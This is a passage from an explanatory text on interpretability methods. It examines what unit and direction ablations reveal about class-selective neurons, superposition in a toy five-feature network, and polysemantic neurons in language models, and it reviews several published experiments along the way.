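Requiring the directions to be perpendicular also limits what the search can find. ResNet18's layers have 64 to 512 units, and a 64-unit layer can have at most 64 mutually perpendicular directions, too few for each of 200 classes to have its own. A layer in superposition could represent more than 64 classes by using directions that are not perpendicular, and the search could miss many of those directions. Because the search is numerical, it may also miss the best perpendicular set. The two checks rule out simple rotation as the full explanation, but they do not show that class-selective directions are absent.

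### Whether a retrained network says anything about the original

A network trained with a penalty on class selectivity may solve the task differently from an ordinary network. If so, its success is weak evidence about what selective units do in ordinary networks.

Networks can learn different solutions to the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Small changes in the settings or the random starting weights led to qualitatively different algorithms from the same training data. How different they are depends on the level of description, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract algorithm that covers both of the main types. The differences still matter for ablation, because it acts on particular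 units.

The evidence from image classifiers also favours the objection. The canonical correlation analysis that counts against simple rotation also shows that the penalised networks represent images differently from ordinary ones. They behave differently too. A follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), found that less selective networks were more robust to naturalistic corruptions of the images but less robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors.

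Language models can have components that are vital to the trained network but unnecessary for the task. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activations in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the typical one and nearly constant across inputs. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, setting four of them to zero lowered average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94%, so they act as fixed offsets, like the imagined unit whose activation is always near 5.

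Sun and colleagues then trained GPT-2, a smaller model, with extra adjustable constants in its attention layers. The massive activations never formed, and the model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2. The added constants supplied the fixed offset that massive activations otherwise provide. Massive activations can therefore be replaced, but the function they serve in models that have them may still be necessary.

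A retrained model can also succeed without a mechanism that the original uses. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, studied induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. They trained a billion-parameter model in the usual way, and another with no training signal on tokens it could have predicted by such copying. The second model was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences. Yet on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples, it scored 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model.

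This suggests that a model can learn these tasks without becoming good at copying. But the correct answer sometimes appeared among the examples in the prompt. When Şahin and colleagues used examples that never contained it, the ordinary model's score fell to 15.1%, while the other model scored 22.1%. Part of the ordinary model's score had apparently come from copying, even though the tasks didn't require it.

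So the objection holds for any particular unit. The penalty experiments leave open whether the bed unit in AlexNet helps the network recognise bedrooms, and they do not weaken the ablation evidence that it does. But they do count against the more general argument that selective units must be responsible for classification because a network could not classify images without them.

Researchers have to intervene on the original network to find out what it relies on. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) proposes comparing the damage from ablating single units that are selective for a feature, such as curves, with the damage from ablating directions that are selective for the same feature but combine several units. If removing the directions does more harm, the network relies more on distributed representations. The comparison is fair only if the units and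 directions are about equally selective, because a search over all directions will usually find one more selective than any single unit.

### When in training selective units matter

It is unclear why classifiers develop class selectivity if they don't need most of it. To investigate, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied how selectivity changes during training. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network whose layers form four successive modules, on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images). Selectivity rose sharply in every module during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell and settled at a lower level in the early and middle modules but stayed high in the last.

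At different points in training, they set units to zero one after another, either starting with the most selective or in random order, and compared the results. Because a network is less accurate early in training, they rescaled accuracy at each epoch before comparing epochs. In two of the three early and middle modules, removing selective units did more damage in the first epochs than later, and in the other the trend was less clear. Removing units in random order was about equally harmful throughout.

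Removing the most selective units from these modules did more harm in the first epochs than later, but even then it did less harm than removing random units. In the last module, removing selective units did more harm throughout training than removing random ones.

Ranadive and colleagues then applied the selectivity penalty to the early and middle modules at different times. A strong penalty (α = −20) from the start of training made the network much less accurate. When the same penalty started after one to five epochs, the network did almost as well as one with no penalty. They conclude that selective units are necessary in the first epoch and that those in the finished network are mostly left over from it. They speculate that the network is nearly linear at first, so later layers can use crude class detectors in earlier layers as a shortcut. In support, they found that the activations of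 early and late layers are much more similar in the first epochs than afterwards.

Calling the early burst of selectivity "necessary" is probably too strong. When they lifted the penalty after four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20, so it could learn without the burst, but more slowly. A penalty this large may also disrupt learning for reasons unrelated to selectivity. With a mean selectivity of 0.3, it adds 20 × 0.3 = 6 to the loss, while the classification loss of a network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes is only about 6.9. Reducing selectivity can therefore lower an untrained network's total loss almost as much as learning to classify. A much milder penalty (α = −1) made little difference even when applied from the start. An equally strong penalty on an unrelated property would show how much of the harm comes from losing selectivity.

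The results for the last module are easier to interpret because they agree with the other evidence. Ablating selective units there does more damage than ablating random ones, and Leavitt and Morcos found that the penalty harms performance most in the final layers.

### Ablation and retraining on the same architecture

In *Beyond receptive fields*, Tian (2026) directly measured how far ablation and retraining can disagree. The networks label every position in a sequence. In one task, they label each position in a simulated stretch of chromosome by which of two populations it came from. The networks have nine convolutional blocks, and each added block lets them draw on more distant positions, from 9 positions with one block to 2,049 with all nine. To test how much this longer reach helps, Tian either removed the last eight blocks from a trained network or trained a one-block network from scratch.

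The answer depended on how the normalisation layers inside the blocks computed the mean and spread they use to rescale activations. Some versions computed them separately at each position, and others computed them along the whole sequence.

| Normalisation | Accuracy lost by ablation | Accuracy lost by retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.425 | 0.374 | 1.1 |
| Each position separately | 0.437 | 0.374 | 1.2 |
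| Whole sequence, all channels separately | 0.417 | 0.042 | 9.8 |
| Whole sequence, channels in groups | 0.410 | 0.045 | 9.1 |

The normalisation layers compute statistics over the whole sequence, which give every position a summary of all the others. In this task, long stretches of chromosome share one label, so the summary is nearly enough to predict the label. A one-block network trained from scratch learns to use the summary from the normalisation layers it has. The ablated network can't use the summary as well, because it has lost most of its normalisation layers along with the blocks, and its remaining weights were trained with those layers in place. With grouped channels, ablation reduced accuracy 8.3 times as much as retraining did across five levels of difficulty, and 16.1 times as much on real human sequences.

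The choice of replacement value cannot explain this gap, because each block adds its output to its input, so removing a block passes the input on unchanged. Ordinary adaptation during retraining is not enough to explain it either. The networks without sequence-wide statistics could also adapt, yet their two drops in performance were nearly equal.

Tian says ablation overstates what the blocks contribute. It does overstate the contribution of their long reach, which such ablations are supposed to measure, but the trained network did lose that much accuracy without the blocks. The ablation figure therefore shows how much this network depends on them. For deciding whether to include the blocks in a new design, the figure from retraining is the right one.

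Confusing them can also distort how an effect appears to change with task difficulty. In another comparison, Tian removed only the blocks with the longest reach and calculated what share of the network's above-chance accuracy remained. After ablation, that share fell from 79% on the easiest version of the task to 28% on the hardest, which would suggest that harder problems require much more long-range processing. With retraining, it fell only from 97% to 90%.

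## A small network with more features than neurons

Nobody has a complete list of the features a real image classifier represents, so researchers can't check an ablation result against a known answer. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training small networks on features they had made up. One of these networks stores five features in two hidden units, so we can work out by hand what an ablation does to each feature.

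### Storing five features in two dimensions

The input *x* is a list of five numbers, one per feature. Each number is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into two hidden units and then tries to reconstruct it:

*h* = *Wx*

output = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

*W* is a table of weights with one column for each feature. Column *i*, written *w*ᵢ, is the direction of feature *i* in the two-dimensional space of *h*. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, then *h* is *w*₁. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of *h* with that feature's direction (*W*ᵀ*h* does this for all five at once). It then adds a constant bias *b* and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the squared difference between the output and the input.

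Networks trained on features that are almost always active give two features perpendicular directions and ignore the other three. But when each feature was active on only 5% of inputs, the best network that Elhage and colleagues found stored all five. Their directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart.

Suppose every direction has length 1 and only feature 1 is active, with value 1. The readout for each feature is then the cosine of its angle to feature 1, which is 1 for feature 1 itself, 0.31 for its two neighbours (features 2 and 5) and −0.81 for the two on the far side (features 3 and 4). The readouts for the four inactive features should all be zero. Without the ReLU, the squared error is 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81² = 1.5, which is worse than the error of 1 from ignoring feature 1. Storing more features than dimensions therefore never reduces the error of a purely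 linear network. With the ReLU, the negative readouts become zero and the error falls to 2 × 0.31² = 0.19. The total over all five features is 0.95, compared with 3 for ignoring three of them. A slightly negative bias removes more of the unwanted signal but also weakens the correct one, and the trained network has longer weight vectors, which compensate for this.

This works only if features rarely occur together. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, each has a readout of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the inactive feature 2, which lies between them, has a readout of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. When each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 10% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each were active on half of inputs, the figure would be 84%.

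### Removing one unit

Here, a feature's retained strength means its own linear readout, before the bias and ReLU, when it alone is active with value 1. Feature 1 lies on the axis of unit 1, and a feature at angle θ from that axis has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). In the intact network, every feature's retained strength is therefore cos² θ + sin² θ = 1. Setting unit 1 to zero leaves sin² θ, and setting unit 2 to zero leaves cos² θ. Feature 2, for example, lies at 72 degrees and keeps 0.90 without unit 1 and 0.10 without unit 2.

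The last two columns of the table give the results after rotating the whole pentagon by 45 degrees.

| Feature | Without unit 1 | Without unit 2 | Rotated, without unit 1 | Rotated, without unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

A researcher who tested only features 1 and 2 in the original network would find a nearly perfect double dissociation. Removing unit 1 abolishes feature 1 and barely affects feature 2, and removing unit 2 does the reverse. The result also passes Davies's test, which compares the two ablations within each task.

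Unit 1 carries all of feature 1, but it also carries 65% of features 3 and 4, and every feature except feature 1 depends on both units. It would therefore still be wrong to conclude that unit 1 handles feature 1 and unit 2 handles feature 2. Claims 1 and 3 are true of unit 1 and feature 1, but claims 2 and 4 fail once the researcher tests all five features.

The misleading dissociation comes entirely from the way the features share the two units. If the features are equally common, choosing mean ablation over zero ablation makes no difference, because the five directions of a regular pentagon add up to zero and each unit's average activation is therefore zero. Ablation can also produce a state that occurs in the intact network. When feature 2 is active with value 1, removing unit 1 leaves *h* = (0, 0.95). The intact network reaches the same state when feature 2 has the value 0.81 and feature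 3 has the value 0.31, and such inputs are uncommon but do occur.

Retained strength also understates some of the damage, because removing a unit changes how features interfere. If only feature 3 is active, removing unit 1 cuts the readout for feature 3 to 0.35 but raises the readout for feature 2 from 0.31 to 0.56, so the damaged network responds more strongly for an absent feature than for the one present. The bias can add to the damage. With a bias of −0.31, just enough to cancel the unwanted signal between neighbours in the intact network, the final output for feature 3 falls to about 5% of its intact value without unit 1 and to 50% without unit 2. This contrast is much sharper than the one between the retained strengths of 0.35 and 0.65, so a threshold later in a network can make a moderate difference in dependence look like a clean dissociation.

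### The same function on different axes

Rotating the pentagon changes which features dissociate. Features 3 and 4 responded identically to both ablations in the original network, but after the rotation they show a nearly perfect double dissociation. Feature 1 no longer depends on one unit more than the other.

The intact network, however, still computes exactly the same function after a rotation. The rotation replaces *W* with *OW*, where *O* is a matrix that turns every direction by the same angle. The output depends on the weights only through *W*ᵀ*W* and the bias, and Elhage and colleagues point out that (*OW*)ᵀ(*OW*) = *W*ᵀ*W*. Training also doesn't favor any orientation, and Elhage and colleagues had to rotate their trained solutions into alignment before comparing them. Two researchers who trained this network from different random starts could therefore find different double dissociations,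 both real, in networks that compute the same function.

The orientation changes how the loss is divided among the features, but not the total. Each column of the table adds up to 2.5, so removing either unit always destroys half of the five features' combined strength. The total stays the same because the pentagon's directions cover the plane evenly, a property that Shi and colleagues describe (*WW*ᵀ is 5/2 times the identity matrix).

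### Removing a feature's own direction

Removing directions instead of units is an improvement because the results no longer depend on the choice of axes. It worked for the two rotated features in the first section, whose directions were perpendicular. In the pentagon, however, removing the direction of feature 1 also weakens the other features. Each feature keeps 1 − cos² θ of its strength, where θ is now its angle to feature 1. For features 1 to 5, this gives 0, 0.90, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.90, the same as removing unit 1 before the rotation. Features 3 and 4 lose about two-thirds of their strength, even though the researcher has removed exactly the right direction for feature 1.

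Elhage and colleagues say superposition makes networks hard to interpret partly because a researcher can't find features one at a time by identifying a direction, removing it and searching what remains. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly argues that changing one feature inevitably disturbs others that share its dimensions.

The damage to other features depends on how the researcher removes feature 1. Removing all activation along *w*₁, negative as well as positive, weakens features 3 and 4 because they point mostly away from feature 1. If the researcher subtracts only the positive part, features 3 and 4 keep their full strength when active alone, but features 2 and 5 still lose 10%. The researcher can also subtract only the network's own readout of feature 1, ReLU(*w*₁ᵀ*h* + *b*), multiplied by *w*₁. With a bias of −0.31, this eliminates feature 1 from the output and leaves the other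 four unchanged, as long as only one feature is active at a time.

So superposition doesn't by itself rule out a selective ablation. But this ablation requires knowing the feature's direction, sign and the threshold for reading it, which are all usually unknown in a trained network. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, covered in a later section, to try to estimate them.

The nonlinear threshold also matters for checking whether an ablation has worked. Shi and colleagues consider two on-or-off features stored in opposite directions on a single line. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a ReLU readout explains about 95% when each feature is on for 5% of inputs. A poor linear probe score therefore doesn't establish that the information is missing.

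### Units with an activation function

The rotation works because the hidden layer, like the residual stream, has no preferred axes. MLP blocks and convolutional layers apply a nonlinear function to each unit's activation separately, which distinguishes the unit axes from other directions.

Suppose the two hidden units also apply ReLU, so that *h* = ReLU(*Wx*). In the original pentagon, both coordinates of feature 4 are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero and the network can't recover the feature. After the 45-degree rotation, the network loses both features 3 and 4. The two orientations no longer compute the same function, so a dissociation between units can't be the result of an arbitrary choice of axes.

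Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this kind with ten features and five hidden units. Many units each came to represent a single feature, especially when features were active often. As features became sparser, more units represented several, and some networks contained both kinds of unit. Special axes therefore make features more likely to line up with units but do not guarantee it. Several features can also share a unit even when there are enough units for every feature. Shi and colleagues describe small networks in which this happened because the random starting weights favoured it.

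Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* that the axes matter in large networks. They compared MLP units in independently trained models on the same inputs, pairing two units from different models if each was the other's closest match. Such matches should be rare if the axes were arbitrary, and untrained networks produced few. In trained language models with about 40,000 to 2 million units, the number of matched units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A fiftyfold increase in units therefore reduces the matched share by a factor of about three to seven. The matched units also became more selective in larger models, while the rest remained less selective.

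Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which the most important features get their own units and the others share units. If that is right, then as networks get larger, removing single units may work well for more units but a smaller fraction of the network. However, they assume superposition in this explanation and do not test for it.

### Computing with shared units

So far the network only stores features and reads them back. To study computation, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, allowing features to be negative. The simplest solution uses two units per feature, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). A network with three features and six units learned this solution. Removing the ReLU(*x*) unit for one feature destroys the output for that feature's positive values but not its negative ones, so even this selective loss isolates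 only half of the computation.

On this plan, the network's 40 units could represent only 20 of the 100 features. When the features were sparse enough, the network learned to share units among features instead. One arrangement that Elhage and colleagues traced shows how ablation can mislead. A unit reads feature *a* with a weight of 2 and feature *b* with a weight of −½, and adds its activation to the outputs for *a* and *b* with weights of ½ and 2. When *b* is −1, the unit's activation is ½, so it adds the correct 1 to the output for *b* and an error of ¼ to the output for *a*. When *a* is 1, the activation is 2, so the unit adds the correct 1 to the output for *a* but also adds 4 to the output for *b*, which should be zero. A second unit prevents this error by strongly suppressing the output for *b* whenever *a* is positive.

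The second unit only keeps *a* from interfering with the output for *b*. If a researcher removes it, the output for *b* becomes badly wrong while the output for *a* stays right, so the unit seems to compute the absolute value of *b*. The researcher could discover its actual role by checking which inputs produce errors, because the errors appear when *a* is positive, even if *b* is absent.

Features can also share neurons much more evenly. The network in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) has 50 hidden units and applies ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. Shi and colleagues recount that training on the usual squared error led it to compute half the features and drop the rest. Training on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, led it to compute all 100. Each feature then used five to seven units,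 and each unit contributed to ten to twelve features. If a feature's units contribute about equally, removing one unit should weaken ten to twelve features by roughly 14% to 20% and leave the other features' own signals largely intact. This would look like a selective loss, even though the affected features may have nothing in common.

The remaining outputs wouldn't be quite normal either. In the intact network, each active feature's output is only about 0.81 of the correct value, because its signal leaks into the outputs of inactive features and a weaker signal leaks less. Removing a unit removes some of this leakage, but the other weights are still set to compensate for it.

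### Overlaps in wide layers and language models

Removing one feature's direction damages other features more in two dimensions than in a larger space. In a space with *m* dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between two random directions averages 1/*m*. Removing one direction therefore weakens a feature along the other by 50% on average in two dimensions, but by only 0.1% in 1,000. These small losses can still add up. If 10,000 features cover 1,000 dimensions evenly, removing one feature's direction destroys that feature and also removes the equivalent of nine more, spread thinly over the other 9,999. Removing 100 directions would weaken a typical feature by about 10%.

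Removing a single unit would then usually cause no visible dissociation, because a feature spread over all 1,000 units loses only about 0.1% when one is missing. A striking loss would suggest that some feature is concentrated on that unit, so dissociations are more informative in wide layers than in the pentagon. The unit could still carry other features that nobody tested.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured how much token directions overlap in four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They took each token's direction from the final weight matrix, which turns the residual stream into a score for each token. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/*m*, where *m* is the model's width. At a width of 4,000, removing one token's direction would reduce another token's strength by about 0.025% on average.

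This is good evidence that the models fit many more token directions than dimensions with little overlap on average. But random directions would also give 1/*m*, so the measurement doesn't show that training produced an arrangement like the pentagon. Liu and colleagues also treated tokens as the features and did not measure the intermediate layers, where most ablation experiments take place.

An average can also hide large overlaps between related features. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to store which words occur in passages of internet text, so the features were correlated as in real language. The networks arranged words by which ones occur together, so the overlap between active features helped to reconstruct them. If two features have an overlap of 0.6, removing the direction of one reduces the other's strength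 by 36%. An ablation would therefore mainly damage related features, and a researcher might mistake this for the loss of a module for the whole topic.

Correlations also affect whether ablation damages the same features in networks trained from different random starts. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the angles between class directions in ten such small networks, using a measure that ignores rotation. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the correlation between networks was 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.80 when correlations linked all the classes. With uncorrelated inputs, then, which features are damaged when a researcher removes a direction depends largely on chance during training. The pentagon is an extreme example, because five interchangeable features can be arranged around it in 12 orders, and the order determines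 which two other features lose most when feature 1's direction is removed.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly peculiar to their networks, whose features were independent and equally common. They were more confident that superposition itself occurs in real networks. Shi and colleagues add that some concepts in language models take up several dimensions or lie along curves, so removing one direction would remove only part of such a concept. The pentagon therefore shows that a double dissociation between units doesn't prove separate functions, but it doesn't show how often real dissociations mislead in this way. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much of the sharing among units in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from perpendicular features that don't line up with the units.

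## Neurons in language models that respond to several concepts

A researcher who tests only two of the pentagon network's five features can find a double dissociation that disappears once someone tests the other three. The problem is worse in a language model because nobody has a complete list of the concepts a unit responds to. So whether removing a unit seems to cause a selective loss depends partly on which concepts the researcher thinks of testing.

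### A unit that responds to French

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched seven language models of the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for units that respond to particular features. They trained probes that could read only one or a few units. If a probe that reads a single unit can tell French from other text, that unit's activation is enough to separate them.

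Researchers found a unit that was active almost only on French text. They set it to zero at every token and measured the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the actual next token. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 units, loss on French text rose by 8% on average. In the largest, which has about 524,000, removing one unit raised it by only 0.2%. Loss on other kinds of text hardly changed.

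If a unit is already near zero on English text, setting it to zero there changes almost nothing. The lack of damage to English therefore adds little to the observation that the unit is inactive on English. The damage to French is more informative, because a unit can respond to French without the model using that response.

Units that detect something accurately are not hard to find, but their accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model relies on them. Dravid and colleagues used the activations of units that recur across models to pick code out of mixed training data almost perfectly. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) found 229 units in the smallest Pythia model that could distinguish German from English well at some point during training. For most of these units, removing that unit alone had no noticeable effect.

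One of the 229 neurons did matter. When Quirke and colleagues fixed it at its average activation on English text, the trained model's loss on German rose by more than 10%. Fixing the neuron removes the information it carried, but later layers also receive the value they normally get when the text is English. Some of the increase in loss may therefore come from signaling the wrong language to those layers.

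Quirke and colleagues also traced how the German unit affects the output. The unit directly makes common German tokens more likely, and it enables units in later layers that detect the start of a German phrase and predict how it continues. Holding the unit's activation constant more than doubled the loss on a set of such phrases. They had selected phrases whose prediction depends heavily on the unit, so the figure doesn't describe German phrases in general.

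The later units predict these phrases, and the German unit works more like a switch that enables them. A researcher who saw only the ablation might conclude that the German unit makes the predictions, but the model learned to predict the phrases early in training, when removing the unit made almost no difference, and only later came to depend on it.

The French unit in the small model satisfies claims 1 and 2, at least for the kinds of text that Gurnee and colleagues tested. "French text" only approximately describes what it responds to, because it also fires on French names in text in other languages. In the large model, the loss after ablation is so small that most of the model's ability to predict French must lie elsewhere. Other units may carry the same information, or the model may recognise French in other ways. Removing one unit cannot distinguish these explanations.

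### Units that detect phrases together

Gurnee and colleagues found a different pattern in the early layers, where they looked for units that respond to any of 21 two-word phrases whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as "social security". For each phrase, many single units separated it almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of the two words. But on a much wider range of text, the same units responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

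The model can still identify the phrase by combining several of these units. For "social security", the sum of three units' activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other observed combination of tokens. Each of the three also responds to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but those phrases rarely activate all three.

Suppose "social security" gives each of three units an activation of 1, and a later unit detects the phrase when the three activations sum to more than 2.5. An unrelated phrase that gives one of the units an activation of 2 and the others 0 doesn't reach the threshold. Removing one of the three units lowers the sum for "social security" to 2, so the model no longer detects it, even though the removed unit supplied only a third of the signal. The model would also stop detecting any other phrase that needs this unit to reach its threshold, but a researcher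 who tested only "social security", "social" and "security" wouldn't notice.

Two-word phrases are suited to this kind of sharing because only one can end at any given token, so the same units never have to represent two of them at once. French, by contrast, is present throughout a text and occurs alongside many other features, which may be why it has its own unit. Nanda, who supervised *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, later wrote that this contrast had helped clarify how superposition works and that the paper's results had largely held up.

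Rotated features probably don't fully explain the sharing. Gurnee and colleagues found that the best single units identified phrases better than the best of a set of random directions. The unit axes are therefore meaningful in these layers, even though each unit responds to many phrases.

### Removing one range of activations

If a unit responds to several concepts at different strengths, a researcher might be able to remove one concept by intervening only when the unit responds at the strength associated with that concept. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They use "neurons" to mean coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP units, and features have little reason to line up with those coordinates.

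For each concept in a dataset, such as sports in a collection of news articles, Haider and colleagues recorded a coordinate's activation on every example. The values for one concept usually formed a bell curve, and different concepts had curves with different averages. They defined the concept's range as

average − 2.5 × standard deviation to average + 2.5 × standard deviation

which covers about 98.8% of a true bell curve. They then chose the coordinates with the largest average magnitude for the concept, taking 50% of them in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama-3.2-3B, a larger model. In one experiment they set these coordinates to zero on every input. In the other, they set a coordinate to zero only when its activation fell within the concept's range.

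The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the concept meant to be removed (the target) and on the other concepts in the same dataset.

| Model and dataset | Target, whole coordinate | Others, whole coordinate | Target, range only | Others, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | −73.5 | −10.3 | −73.7 | −4.4 |
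| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | −79.5 | −69.6 | −79.7 | −59.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia topics | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

Removing only the range damaged the target about as much as removing the whole coordinate, and damaged everything else less. It also did less harm to the Llama model's general ability to predict text. Perplexity, which is derived from the loss and is lower when predictions are better, was 7.0 on Wikipedia text for the intact model. Removing whole coordinates raised it to between 11.6 and 12.8, while removing ranges raised it to about 8.

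The result is fairly selective in GPT-2 but not in Llama, where accuracy on the other concepts still fell by 48 to 66 points. Overlap between the bell curves probably explains part of this. If two concepts have curves of equal width, the range for one includes only 7% of the other's activations when their averages are four standard deviations apart, but 69% at two and 93% at one. In Llama, the overlap exceeded half in 56% of the comparisons for news topics and 76% for emotions, although Haider and colleagues describe it as limited. The overlap was lower in GPT-2 on all three datasets.

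The way they chose coordinates may also exaggerate the damage from removing whole coordinates. They ranked coordinates by average magnitude on the target concept, without comparing it with the magnitude on other concepts. A coordinate that is large on every input therefore ranks high for every concept, even if it is a fixed offset that doesn't help distinguish between them.

### Whether a range can carry a function

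Removing ranges gives better results, but this does not establish that a range carries the concept. Removing a range takes effect only when the activation looks like the target concept, so it zeroes more coordinates on sports articles than on business articles. We would therefore expect it to harm sports more even if the coordinates had no special role in representing sports. In the extreme case, a researcher could build a device that recognises sports articles and then destroys the whole layer. The loss would be perfectly selective but would not be evidence of where the model represents sports.

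A fairer comparison would zero as many coordinates on each input as the range method does, but choose them at random. If the range method still reduced performance on sports articles more than random zeroing did, the effect would depend on the values within the range and not only on the number of coordinates zeroed.

It is also unclear whether the rest of the model treats each range of activations separately. Later weights multiply a coordinate's activation, so an activation of 6 normally contributes three times as much as an activation of 2. To use values around 2 for one concept and values around 6 for another, the model would need a later unit that responds to one range and not the other. Units with thresholds can do this in combination, but Haider and colleagues did not trace any that do. A direct test would set a coordinate to a value in the sports range while the model processes a business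 article and check whether the output moves towards sports.

The obvious alternative is to use a direction that combines many coordinates. Haider and colleagues tested one in a middle layer of Llama, the difference between the average activations for the target concept and for the other concepts. When they removed all activation along that direction, the model lost the target and the other concepts alike, and perplexity became very high. When they instead subtracted a fixed multiple of the difference on every input, the results for most concepts were comparable to those from removing ranges, but at least one target concept was barely affected and perplexity rose much more. These results count against that particular direction but don't rule out others, since the difference between two averages can include properties unrelated to the concept.

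For now, a range is better understood as a description of when a coordinate takes certain values than as a component with its own function. The results support claim 1, and in GPT-2 they support claim 2 for the concepts in each dataset. Claim 4 would also require the range to stay the same when the set of inputs changes, but the average and standard deviation that define the range come from one dataset.

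### Units that distinguish senses of a word

A unit that responds to "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers may be responding to the word itself rather than to two unrelated concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested how often this happens by comparing activations for the same word with different meanings and for different words with the same meaning. In all nine models they studied, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word produced more similar activations than sharing a meaning.

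Some apparent polysemanticity may come from how researchers divide up the inputs. For example, removing a unit for the word "bank" could harm the model's performance equally on both senses of the word, and a researcher who counts the senses as separate concepts would conclude that the unit has two functions.

Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for units that separate the senses. For each unit, they took the difference between its average activations on the two senses and divided it by the standard deviation. They called a unit sense-selective if the result was above 2 and sense-blind if it was below 0.5 and the unit was reasonably active. Fewer than 1% of units were sense-selective.

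They then replaced the activations of selected units in GPT-2 with their averages, across all layers but only at the position of the ambiguous word. They did this for 53 words, ablating 142 units from each group, and measured the change in perplexity on sentences that used each sense.

| Measure | Without A-selective units | Without B-selective units | Without sense-blind units | Without random units |
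|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change on sense A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Change on sense B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Specificity is the size of the difference between the two changes. It averages 1.59 for the sense-selective groups, which is 6.6 times the figure for sense-blind units and about five times the figure for random units. Random units are a better comparison because sense-blind units, by definition, have similar activations on both senses, so replacing them with an average should affect both senses about equally.

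The two sense-selective groups also show a double dissociation that passes Davies's test, because removing the units selective for one sense harms performance on that sense more than removing the other group does. The evidence is much weaker for sense A than for sense B, where the perplexity change of 2.62 stands out clearly. Removing random units changed perplexity on sense A by 0.64, more than the 0.55 from removing the units selective for it, although in the opposite direction. A change of 0.55 may therefore be within the range that removing any 142 units can produce.

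The effects are small in absolute terms. In a related experiment, Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much an ablation shifts the model's whole set of predicted probabilities, using KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. The shifts were only about 0.0001 to 0.001. Removing sense-selective units shifted the probabilities three to five times as much as removing the other groups in models with up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 to 13 billion. The sense-selective units help tell the senses apart, but the model evidently has other ways to do it, including processing the surrounding words again in later layers.

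### Masking and amplifying the same unit

A small loss may also hide how strongly a unit can affect the output. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to estimate the features in GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, grouped features with similar meanings, and estimated how many groups each unit is connected to. A few units had strong connections to more than 500 groups.

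Gong and colleagues multiplied each unit's activation by a factor between 0 and 20 and measured how far the predicted next token moved towards the features connected to the unit. Units with more features generally had larger effects. But masking some of the units with more than 500 features had less effect than masking units with fewer features, while amplifying them had far more effect.

Amplifying a unit has a larger effect than masking it partly because amplifying changes the activation more. Masking a unit with an activation of 1 changes it by 1, while multiplying the activation by 20 changes it by 19. If the rest of the model responded in proportion, amplification would have 19 times the effect. But that would not explain why the order of the units reverses, because a unit with half the effect of another when masked would also have half the effect when amplified.

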